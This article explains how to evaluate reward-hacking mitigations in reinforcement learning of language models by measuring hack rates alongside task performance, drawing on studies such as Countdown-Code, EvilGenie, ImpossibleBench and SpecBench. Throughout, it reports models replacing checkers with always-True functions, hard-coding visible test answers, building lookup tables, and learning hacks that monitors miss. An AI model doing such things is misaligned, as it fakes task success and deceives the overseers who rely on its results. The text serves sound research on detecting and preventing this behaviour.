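# Reporting Reward Hacking Mitigations at Matched Task Performance

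## How a mitigation can reduce hacking by stopping a model from learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers of large language models use it widely on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers and coding problems with tests. Researchers call the program a verifier and this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

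Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. A mitigation is any change that developers make to training, data, prompts or environment to reduce it. The usual evidence that a mitigation works is a fall in the hack rate, the share of responses that exploit the flaw. But models mostly learn to hack during training, so a change that stops a model from learning much of anything can also lower the hack rate. A chart of hack rates may look the same whether the model learned the task without hacking or learned very little.

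### Training on an automatic score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop when a second model does the scoring. The model being trained generates responses to a set of prompts, the second model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the trained model's weights. In RLVR, a program does the scoring instead and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

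A common algorithm for the adjustment, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which rewards of (1, 0, 1, 0) produce advantages of (1, −1, 1, −1). If all four responses had earned the same reward, every difference from the average would be zero and the group would add nothing to the update.

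This calculation uses only the score. The score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, so a program that scores 1 by exploiting the tests counts exactly as much as a correct program that scores 1.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the second kind. The puzzle is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once. The prompt supplies two Python files, one with a blank for the arithmetic expression and one with a function that checks it, and the model returns edited versions of both. After some training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote that its search had found no valid expression, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 works. It then replaced the checking function with one that always returns True, left the expression empty and passed. On the same numbers, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct left the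 checking function alone and changed the target from 57 to 175, a total it had already reached.

The loophole, or the flaw that makes hacking possible, is the editable files in this case. To find out whether a model can still do the work, an experimenter needs to separately measure task performance, which is the share of problems the model solves as intended. This is measured with the loophole closed or with checks that the model cannot alter.

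### Where the hacked responses go

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) sorts every response as correct, a hack (a wrong answer that the verifier accepts) or rejected. The three shares add up to 100%, so when a mitigation reduces the share of hacks, the combined share of correct and rejected answers rises by the same amount.

Suppose a run with the loophole open ends with 30% of responses correct, 60% hacked and 10% rejected, and a mitigation brings the hacks down to 5%. That same 5% hack rate can accompany very different changes in task performance. If correct answers stay at 30%, the model has kept what it learned of the task, and most of the former hacks are now genuine but failed attempts at problems it cannot solve. The proxy reward drops sharply in this case, but that does not count against the mitigation. If correct answers fall to 10%, the mitigation has suppressed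 task learning along with hacking. If they rise to 60%, hacking had been displacing real work on the task, which resumed once hacking was no longer rewarded.

The same calculation shows how reward can rise while a model gets worse. If the verifier accepts a share *p* of responses, and a share *q* of those are hacks, then the correct share of all responses is *p*(1 − *q*). When *p* goes from 50% to 80% and *q* goes from 10% to 60%, the proxy reward rises by 30 points but the correct share falls from 45% to 32%. In Moya and colleagues' idealised model of training, the correct share falls at a given point exactly when the loss from the shift towards hacks outweighs the gain from higher acceptance, which means that *p* times the rate at which *q* rises exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate at which *p* rises.

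A mitigation should reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, which the paper calls "selective control". The paper proves that no method can guarantee this from the verifier's feedback alone. Suppose we swap the labels "correct" and "hacked" among the accepted responses. The verifier gave all of them a 1, so the training record stays the same, but an update that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other. Regularisation, which limits how far training can move the model, has the same problem because it uses no extra information about correctness. A given method may still work well on a given task, but the experimenter has to check this with information from outside the training loop.

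How far a general loss of learning could lower a hack rate depends on where the hacking came from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts in the literature. One is that a model inherits its hacking from the starting model, before reinforcement learning, and the other is that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Where amplification is the main cause, fewer training steps or a weaker reward signal will tend to lower the hack rate, and not training at all will usually leave it near zero. Models with a long training history can be exceptions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, for instance by searching the repository's history for the fix. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in earlier training environments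 that did leak.

Leaving a model untrained is no use if it needs to learn the task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares its proposed mitigation with a "frozen" policy that stops learning after an initial phase. In continuous-control tasks, where the policy steers simulated bodies, the frozen policy did substantially worse than the mitigation, which roughly matched a learner trained on the true reward.

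### When hacking crowds out real work

Hacking can displace nearly everything a model would otherwise have learned in training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. They measured hacking with write access to that function and problem-solving without it. Phi-4-mini-instruct, trained with no mitigation, hacked 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems. The same model solved 15.2% when it was trained without write access.

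The paper's best mitigation measures a "shortcut" signal in the model's internal activations and cuts the reward of responses that score high on it. It reduced hacking to 24.9% and raised the solve rate to 12.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it reduced hacking from 78.9% to 15.1% and raised the solve rate from 1.9% to 5.1%, compared with a solve rate of 6.8% when the model was trained without the loophole.

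For two of the weaker methods, though, ranking by hack rate would favor the one with the lower solve rate. On Phi-4-mini, a version of the method that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward left hacking at 64.8% and solving at 4.2%. Suppressing the shortcut signal while the model generates its training responses left hacking at 72.3% and solving at 6.1%.

Wu and Tang also looked at why hacking took over. In all five training runs of each model, which differed only in random seed, the model first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to honest attempts, and later rewrote the tests successfully. The models returned to hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. So although a change that weakens all learning may hold hacking back, one that mainly weakens learning from correct answers can speed it up.

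In a larger case, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a coding model on tasks from real software repositories and used a monitor that flags suspected hacks to penalise behaviour such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that triggered the monitor fell from 37.8% to 1.3%, and the share that passed the tests without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The raw pass rate, which also counts hacked passes, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the mitigation would have looked harmful if judged by that proxy alone. However, the training penalised the model for what the monitor found, and the model may have learned to hack in ways the monitor misses. Some of the 20-point gain could therefore be undetected hacking.

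### The Countdown-Code experiment

Khalifa and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with the two editable files, because its solutions are very easy to check. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file reports success. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target and uses the original numbers correctly. A hack is a response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. They trained with the proxy reward plus a basic reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for evaluation.

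The first experiment ran reinforcement learning directly on eight off-the-shelf models, and only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle even though the loophole was available.

Then they added a step that many developers use, fine-tuning a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated, unprompted, when it could not find an answer, and some of these cheats passed the test too. Cheats made up about 1.2% of the final set, fewer than 200 examples.

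That was enough for some models to learn to hack. Their hack rates were still near zero after fine-tuning, but hacking was established within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely output. True reward fell as hacking increased. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a follow-up with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, hacking began earlier when the percentage was higher, and Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% at all three percentages.

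Khalifa and colleagues tested mitigations on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. They tried adding two different instructions. The milder one told the model not to modify the test file and to use "legitimate arithmetic". The stricter one, partly in capitals, also forbade "any tricks to bypass the math checks" and warned that attempts would invalidate the solution. They also tried subtracting 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward when they detected a hack, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to use the loophole and drops that instruction at test time. In a separate run, they removed the hacked examples before fine-tuning and changed nothing else.

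| Condition | Hack rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | about 96% | at most 4% |
| Milder prompt | below 20% | about 40% |
| Stricter prompt | below 20% | zero |
| Reward penalties | below 20% | recovers and keeps rising |
| Hacked examples removed first | near zero | about 78% |

The 4% follows from the definitions, since a response cannot be both hacked and correct. Inoculation prompting also brought hacking below 20%, while the true reward fell early and then partly recovered.

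During reinforcement learning, the prompts suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but the penalties did better on true reward. Under the stricter prompt, the model solved no puzzles and hacked in fewer than 20% of responses, so more than 80% of its responses must have failed the test. It had largely stopped earning reward, either by solving puzzles or by hacking. It is unclear why an instruction not to cheat would have this effect. The model may have kept collecting the formatting reward after it stopped solving puzzles, but the experiment does not settle this.

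The GRPO arithmetic helps explain why the penalties worked. Take a group of four responses: one correct, two hacked and one failed. With no penalty the rewards are (1, 1, 1, 0), and the update reinforces the hacks as much as the correct answer. A penalty of 0.25 changes the advantages to (1, 0.33, 0.33, −1.67), which still reinforces the hacks, but less strongly. A penalty of 0.75 gives (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1), so the update discourages the hacks and reinforces the correct answer more strongly. That fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. But if a group contains one hack and three failures, the hack's advantage is +1.73 with or without any of these penalties, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, so penalties of this kind need a model that solves some of the problems honestly.

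They also need a detector. In Countdown-Code, every hack tampers with a file, so comparing the files before and after finds them all, but few real environments allow such a simple check. The run with the hacked examples removed needed a check of true correctness only once, before training, and it has the best score in the table. The model went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the loophole still open, and hacking stayed near zero. This shows that the 1.2% of examples that were removed, and not fine-tuning in general, caused the hacking when they were included.

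The same model reached a true reward of 78% when it never learned to hack, which gives a baseline for judging the other results. With the milder prompt it reached 40%, so it missed about half of what it could have learned, and with the stricter prompt it learned none of it. Comparing the prompts only with the unmitigated run hides these losses. That run's true reward was at most 4%, so the stricter prompt could hardly lower it, and the milder prompt looks like a large improvement.

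## Measuring hacking and task performance separately

To measure both hacking and task performance, we sort responses as before, into *c* correct responses, *h* hacks and *f* honest failures.

### Three hack rates

Every hack rate has *h* as its numerator, but papers use different denominators. Suppose two models each try 100 problems with the loophole open. Model A solves 40, hacks 10 and fails 50. Model B solves 5, hacks 5 and fails 90.

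| Hack rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all responses | *h* / (*c* + *h* + *f*) | 10% | 5% |
| Over rewarded responses | *h* / (*h* + *c*) | 20% | 50% |
| Over unsolved problems | *h* / (*h* + *f*) | 16.7% | 5.3% |

Model B looks safer on the first and third rates and much worse on the second, although the responses are the same throughout.

The hack rate over all responses is how often a user will get a hack from the model. That makes it useful for estimating harm, but a model can also have a low rate because it is too weak to earn any reward.

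The rate over rewarded responses is the chance that a passing response was a hack, which is *q* in the formula from the previous section. Khalifa and colleagues used it when they tested their Countdown-Code models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They argue that a response that fails the visible tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the scoring, so it gives no evidence about hacking. If those responses counted, a model that failed every test would have a hack rate of zero without being any more honest.

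The hacking rates in their own mitigation results depend heavily on which responses are counted. Both of their prompts brought hacking below 20% of all responses. Among rewarded responses, the rate was at most about a third under the milder prompt. Under the stricter prompt it was 100%, assuming the model hacked at all, because the model solved nothing.

Model B's 50% on the second rate comes from only ten responses, and the rate is undefined for a model that earns no reward. The rate also falls when a model gets better at the task without hacking any less. If Model A turned 40 of its failures into correct answers and still hacked 10 times, its rate would drop from 20% to 11%.

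The rate over unsolved problems is how often the model cheats when it doesn't produce a real solution. It helps in comparing models of different strength, because a stronger model fails less often and so has fewer chances to hack. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) faced this issue in *EvilGenie*, which uses a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems in which agents can read and edit the test files. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less often, but the problems stayed the same as the models improved, so the hacking may have moved to harder tasks. Dividing by unsolved problems only partly corrects for this, since the problems that a strong model leaves unsolved are also harder.

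*EvilGenie* also gives an example of an unclear denominator. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests 5% of the time on a set of coding tasks prone to hacking. Gabor and colleagues wanted to compare this with their own result but could not tell whether the 5% was a share of all tasks or only of those where the model passed the visible tests. Their own data give 4.2% by the first method and 8.7% by the second. If a paper reports *c*, *h* and *f*, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

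### Deciding what counts as a hack

Some responses solve the problem correctly but also tamper with the test. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems and let its code overwrite the function that runs the tests. For each response, they checked whether the code passed the real tests, whether it defined its own version of the test function, and whether it passed that version. They counted a response as a hack only when the code passed its own version and failed the real tests. With no mitigation, the trained model hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the test function.

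For task performance, that 14% counts as correct. But the model tried to replace the test in 93% of its responses, so a hack rate of 79% understates how often it tampered. These attempts can also be an early sign of hacking. In one experiment in *Steering RL Training*, a perfect detector removed every hack from the training updates, but attempts to overwrite the test kept growing and the final hack rate rose slightly to 0.9%. In some unmitigated runs, the model at first tampered with the test while still answering correctly, and later moved to plain hacking.

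It is therefore better to record correctness and tampering separately for each response. This also captures failed hacking attempts, which are missed when only passing responses are checked. For example, Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes hard-coded the answers to a few visible tests and still failed the others.

Tampering can be harmless too. Google's Gemini agent sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently because it had learned to clean up its own test files. Gabor and colleagues classified this as misaligned behaviour but not as hacking. They did count one case as hacking because the agent edited the script before its last test run, even though its submitted solution was correct.

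Ordinary overfitting is harder to separate from hacking, because in both cases a program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Khalifa and colleagues give an example of each, both written by Qwen3-8B. The program they count as a hack was supposed to add up the squares of a list, but it had a separate branch for each visible test and returned 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else. The program they count as a mistake used a general sorting method but did not set the smallest element to 1, a bug the visible tests missed because they all already contained a 1.

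Hidden tests misclassify solutions often enough to distort a hack rate. In *EvilGenie*, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged that seven were hacks and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The other three used heuristics, which are shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. Counting all 14 as hacks would have doubled the total. The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions, as three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every test.

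Whether heuristics count as hacks can affect the measured hack rate more than any other part of the definition. GPT-5 judged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs to be hacks in the strict sense, and 25.3% when heuristics were included.

Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of those nine problems, compared with one of the other 145.

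Finally, some responses will accidentally meet almost any definition of a hack. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that a control model trained on the true reward can also produce outputs that count as hacks. The flawed reward accounts only for hacking above the control's level.

### Measuring with the loophole open and closed

A model may hack a problem that it could have solved, so *c* understates what it can do when the loophole is open. Hacking cannot succeed when the loophole is closed, so a hack rate of zero doesn't show what the model would do if it had the chance. The experimenter therefore has to test the model under both conditions. Wu and Tang did this by testing with and without write access to the test function. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026)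 also measured coding performance with the loophole disabled.

A low score with the loophole closed may mean that the model has lost the ability to solve the problem, or that it still can but makes only a token attempt because that was enough in training. The model fails at the task in either case, but the second problem may be easier to reverse.

How the experimenter closes the loophole also affects the performance score. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that hiding the tests from coding agents cut successful cheating to near zero but also lowered their scores on ordinary tasks, presumably because the agents had been using the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored the scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways, such as by writing special cases for particular tests. Performance scores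 measured with hidden tests are therefore not comparable with those measured with read-only tests.

Other settings can shift the results just as much. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on altered versions of the tasks rose from 33% to 38%. On another set of altered tasks, rewording the prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, with no statistically significant change in performance on the originals. Khalifa and colleagues' most susceptible model hacked about 11 percentage points less often when it sampled at a temperature of 1 than when it always chose its most likely output. Experimenters comparing mitigations should keep all these settings the same for every model.

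### Why the proxy reward cannot measure task performance

If each pass earns one point, the proxy reward is *c* + *h*. Model A earns 50 points, Model B earns 10, and a model that hacks every problem earns 100. By this score, the model that hacks every problem looks the most capable, and a successful mitigation can look harmful, as the Qwen Team's did.

This is easy to avoid when the tests give a clear answer, and harder when the task is open-ended. In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, a model answers patients' questions. The reward gives full marks for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half marks for agreeing with the patient's wrong guess. They measured performance only by agreement with the physician, which excludes the part of the reward that the model can exploit.

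In another of their environments, the model writes short biographies, and the reward combines scores for the number of facts, the proportion that are true, and overall quality. The model hacks this reward by inventing many facts. The performance measure is the sum of the same three scores, so inventing facts can raise it too. If a mitigation lowers this sum, the model may be writing worse biographies or may only have stopped inventing facts. The number and proportion of true facts would be easier to interpret, because invented facts cannot raise either one.

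### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Instead of sorting responses into groups, an experimenter can run each program on tests that the agent could see and on tests that it could not, and use the difference as a continuous measure of hacking. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, do this for 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features in ways that the written specification already requires. The gap is

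Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each worked on their own, but the database failed when a single query needed all three.

In a much more blatant case, on the C compiler task, a Codex agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure picked the lookup table because it kept the program with the highest score on the visible tests.

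The gap tends to be larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). This trend describes the worst runs, not the typical one, and the fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is a very broad definition. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. The SQL database above is a bad program, but it shows little sign of exploiting anything.

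*SpecBench* also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision against a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs. Since nobody had developed it against *SpecBench*'s visible tests, the gap cannot come from exploiting them. Part of the gap on this task must therefore come from differences between the visible and hidden tests.

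The gap can also mislead when it is reported without the two pass rates. A program that does not work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero. The genuine but half-working compiler from the Codex run has a gap of 10 points, which is smaller than the gap for Claude's compiler, even though Claude's passes almost twice as many hidden tests.

The agents in *SpecBench* generally passed nearly all the visible tests. When every agent does this, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is roughly 100 minus the hidden pass rate, so it adds almost no information beyond the hidden pass rate itself. A mitigation that made the model a better programmer would shrink the gap even if the model remained just as willing to cheat. The hidden pass rate is a reasonable measure of task performance, but the gap is more useful for finding suspicious programs to inspect than for measuring how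 often the model hacks.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* makes hacks easy to identify. Zhong and colleagues took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bug-fixing tasks in real software from SWE-bench, then changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains alongside the wrong one, so no consistent program can pass both. They instruct the agent to follow the written instructions even if the tests contradict them, so any pass is a hack. For SWE-bench, they removed altered tasks whose tests still passed with the original fix or with no change to the code.

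GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These rates don't measure task performance. Because *c* is always zero, the rates over all responses and over unsolved problems are equal, and the rate over rewarded responses is 100% after a single hack. A model that outputs gibberish scores a perfect 0%, the same as a model that notices the faulty test and reports it. Zhong and colleagues therefore show each model's performance on the original tasks next to its cheating rate.

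A mitigation study needs to measure task performance as well as cheating, because a mitigation could lower the cheating rate just by making the model worse at programming. Cheating on the SWE-bench tasks can take skill, and more capable models generally cheated more on them. Models also cheated more often when the original version of the task was easier, perhaps because an agent has to understand a complicated codebase before it can find a shortcut.

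Gabor and colleagues also object that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* correct a test that is wrong. The instructions forbid this, but some users would want it. A high cheating rate on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence of bad behaviour than the same rate on problems the model could have solved honestly.

### Hacks that the detector misses

On most tasks, a program or a judge model has to find the hacks, and its errors carry over into the reported rate. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of hacks and wrongly flags a share *e* of all other responses. If the true hack rate over all responses is *H*, the reported rate is

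*R* = *sH* + *e*(1 − *H*)

Two reported rates are comparable only if *s* and *e* are about the same for both models, and sometimes they are not. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a Claude Haiku 4.5 monitor that could not see the model's reasoning caught 86% of the hacks by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on altered LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 61% of the hacks by models that had gone through character training.

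Suppose both kinds of model hacked 30% of the time and the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of other responses. The reported rates would be about 27% and 20%. Character training would appear to have cut hacking by more than a quarter, even though the true rate was unchanged. On altered SWE-bench tasks, catch rates differed mostly because the models hacked different tasks, so this problem may arise even if the detector treats the models' hacks the same way.

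The risk is greatest when the experimenter measures the hack rate with the same monitor that penalised hacks during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that training can push a model towards the hacks that the monitor misses. Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps only partly. Wong and colleagues found that judges not used in training also became less accurate, and that a monitor's accuracy before training did not predict its accuracy during training.

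Detectors can also miss the start of hacking. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), two existing detectors reached F1 scores of at most 53% and 43% early in training, before the hacks were obvious in the text. F1 combines the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A chart based on such a detector could show hacking starting later than it did.

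Judges that detect cheating well on simple tasks may not do so on complicated ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a judge missed, the model had justified its change as "backward compatibility".

Where a program can check for hacks exactly, as in Countdown-Code, experimenters should use it. Otherwise they can label a random sample of each model's responses by hand, including responses that the detector did not flag, and estimate *s* and *e* for each model. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected hack rate:

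*H* = (*R* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Khalifa and colleagues did part of this for their HumanEval and LeetCode tests. They compared their monitor with human labels separately for models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to detect the large increases they found, but it would be weak support for a difference of a few points between mitigations.

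### Which capability to measure

The most direct measure of task performance uses new problems of the kind in the training data, since those are what a mitigation might stop the model from learning. Tests of more general ability can give a very different picture. Besides LeetCode, the training task, Wu and Tang tested their models on two easier sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. These are the solve rates for Phi-4-mini, all without write access to the tests:

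| Training condition | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole closed | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Loophole open, no mitigation | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Loophole open, best mitigation | 12.0% | 65.2% | 51.0% |

Training with the loophole open reduced the model's solve rate by more than 90% on LeetCode but by only 8% on MBPP. Someone who looked only at MBPP would conclude that hacking had barely hurt task performance and that a mitigation could recover little. The HumanEval and MBPP scores show that the model could still write working code, so its near-total failure on LeetCode was not due to a general loss of programming ability.

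The opposite mistake is to measure only the training task. For example, a mitigation might teach a model never to edit test files. This would not lower its performance on LeetCode, but it could make the model less useful in real software projects, where updating tests is often part of the job. Detecting this requires at least one evaluation in which the behaviour that looks like hacking is sometimes correct.

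The chosen measure also needs to be able to show differences in performance. Wong and colleagues recommend tasks on which the model does not already score near its maximum before training, so that there is room for improvement. Scores near zero cause a similar problem. In Wu and Tang's experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, LeetCode solve rates differed by only about five points between unmitigated training and training with the loophole closed. The solve rates for every mitigation they tried on this model fell between those two, which makes the effects on performance hard to rank.

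Hack rates need to be measured just as broadly, because hacking can spread beyond the environment where a model learned it. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown-Code and then tested it on HumanEval. Of its responses that passed the visible tests, 38% were hacks, up from 3% for the original model. On HumanEval, the trained model hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead of overwriting the checking function. Adding reward penalties during the Countdown-Code training lowered the HumanEval hack rate to 15%, still five times the original model's rate.

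## The baseline runs a mitigation needs to be compared with

Suppose a mitigated model solves 19% of its test problems and hacks in 3% of its responses. To judge that result, we need to compare it with the model before training, a model given the same training without the mitigation, and a model given the same training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues make all three comparisons. They also test mitigations with a monitor that never makes a mistake.

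### What each comparison shows

Evaluating the starting model shows how much the training added and whether the hacking came from this training. This baseline takes the least compute because it only needs an evaluation. In *Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses before training. Measuring a rate this low takes many samples. *SimHack* (2026), which uses the same loophole, draws 1,024 responses per problem from the starting model. At a rate of 0.09%, that many responses would contain about one hack or attempt on average, and ten would usually contain none.

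Comparing a run with the starting model's solve rate also shows whether a mitigation made the model worse. Some of the penalties Wong and colleagues tried led the model to write valid Python that made no attempt at the problem, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. A model that does this has a hack rate of zero, so they count a run as a failure if its share of correct answers drops below half the starting model's. Only 12 of their 670 training runs failed, for this or other reasons. One of the 12 was trained without a loophole, so a clean-trained baseline can fail too.

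The unmitigated run shows whether there was any hacking to prevent. Six of the eight off-the-shelf models in the Countdown-Code experiment never learned to hack, so any mitigation would have seemed to work on them. Hacking also depends on the training data. All ten of Wong and colleagues' unmitigated runs hacked on their standard LeetCode problems, but only six of ten did on an easier set. An experimenter who tests a mitigation on easier problems therefore needs an unmitigated run on the same problems.

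The clean-trained baseline shows how much of the task the model learns when hacking earns nothing. It also gives a target for the hack rate when the starting model already hacks. For example, in the medical chat environment, Qwen3-4B sometimes agreed with patients' wrong guesses before any training. The best judge-based mitigation there cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points from the unmitigated level, down to the clean-trained level. The model performed no worse than in the unmitigated run, but it may still have learned less medicine than the clean-trained model.

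Running a mitigation with perfect labels separates the monitor's mistakes from the weaknesses of the method. Perfect labels remove the problem found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where training pushes a model towards the hacks that the monitor misses. Screening, an alternative to penalizing flagged responses, drops them from the update. Even with perfect labels, hacking still took over in four of ten runs when Wong and colleagues used screening for 400 steps. The labels didn't count correct answers that also overwrote the test function as hacks, so training still rewarded those answers, and more accurate detection of the labeled hacks could not have fixed this.

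### Learning retained

The starting model and the clean-trained baseline give a scale for the performance of a mitigated model:

learning retained = (*P*<sub>mitigated</sub> − *P*<sub>start</sub>) / (*P*<sub>clean</sub> − *P*<sub>start</sub>)

Each *P* is task performance, measured the same way for all three models. Suppose the model in the opening example solved 12% of the problems before training, and the clean-trained baseline solves 22%. The mitigated model solves 19%, so it gained 7 points to the baseline's 10 and retained 70% of the learning. Dividing 19 by 22 gives 86%, which overstates the learning retained, because a model that had learned nothing would get 55% by that method. On the learning-retained scale, a model that learned nothing gets zero, and one that ends up worse than it started gets a negative score.

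The biography environment from the previous section shows how this ratio can go wrong. Its three scores each run from 0 to 1: detail (the number of facts), correctness (the share that are true) and quality. The loophole is that the training reward counts detail twice. These are Wong and colleagues' averages over ten runs, except for the starting model, which they evaluated once:

| Score | Starting model | Clean-trained | Unmitigated | Best judge-based mitigation |
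|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the three | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.27 |

(Their own performance measure also subtracts a small penalty for overly simple writing.)

On the summed score, the unmitigated run retained 115% of the learning and the mitigated run 68%, but the unmitigated run's lead comes entirely from invented detail. On correctness alone, the unmitigated run scores −46% and the mitigated run 35%. The mitigation fully suppressed hacking, but the model gained only about a third as much accuracy as it did from clean training. This comparison is inexact because the mitigated run used an easier set of biographies.

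The ratio is also unstable when clean training adds little. Clean training raised the quality score by only 0.07, and the clean-trained score has a standard error of 0.02. The mitigated model's learning retained on quality is 114%, but it would be 160% if the clean-trained score were 0.02 lower and 89% if that score were 0.02 higher. When the gain from clean training is this small relative to the noise, the three scores are more informative than the ratio.

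### The December 2025 LeetCode benchmark

*Steering RL Training* included a starting model, an unmitigated run, a clean-trained baseline and perfect labels in one benchmark. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems and tested it on another 113, with ten responses to each. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that it could overwrite the function. Code that passed earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

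Hacking became the dominant behavior after about 80 to 100 steps in every unmitigated run. The unmitigated models had a hack rate of 79%, compared with about 0% for both the starting model and the clean-trained baseline. The tests used other names for the evaluation function, so the models had learned more than to write one particular name.

The benchmark applied penalties and screening with several monitors:

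- perfect labels;
- the same labels with random errors, so that they were 90% or 70% accurate;
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations;
- a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the responses.

Each combination had three training runs. With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than the clean-trained baseline.

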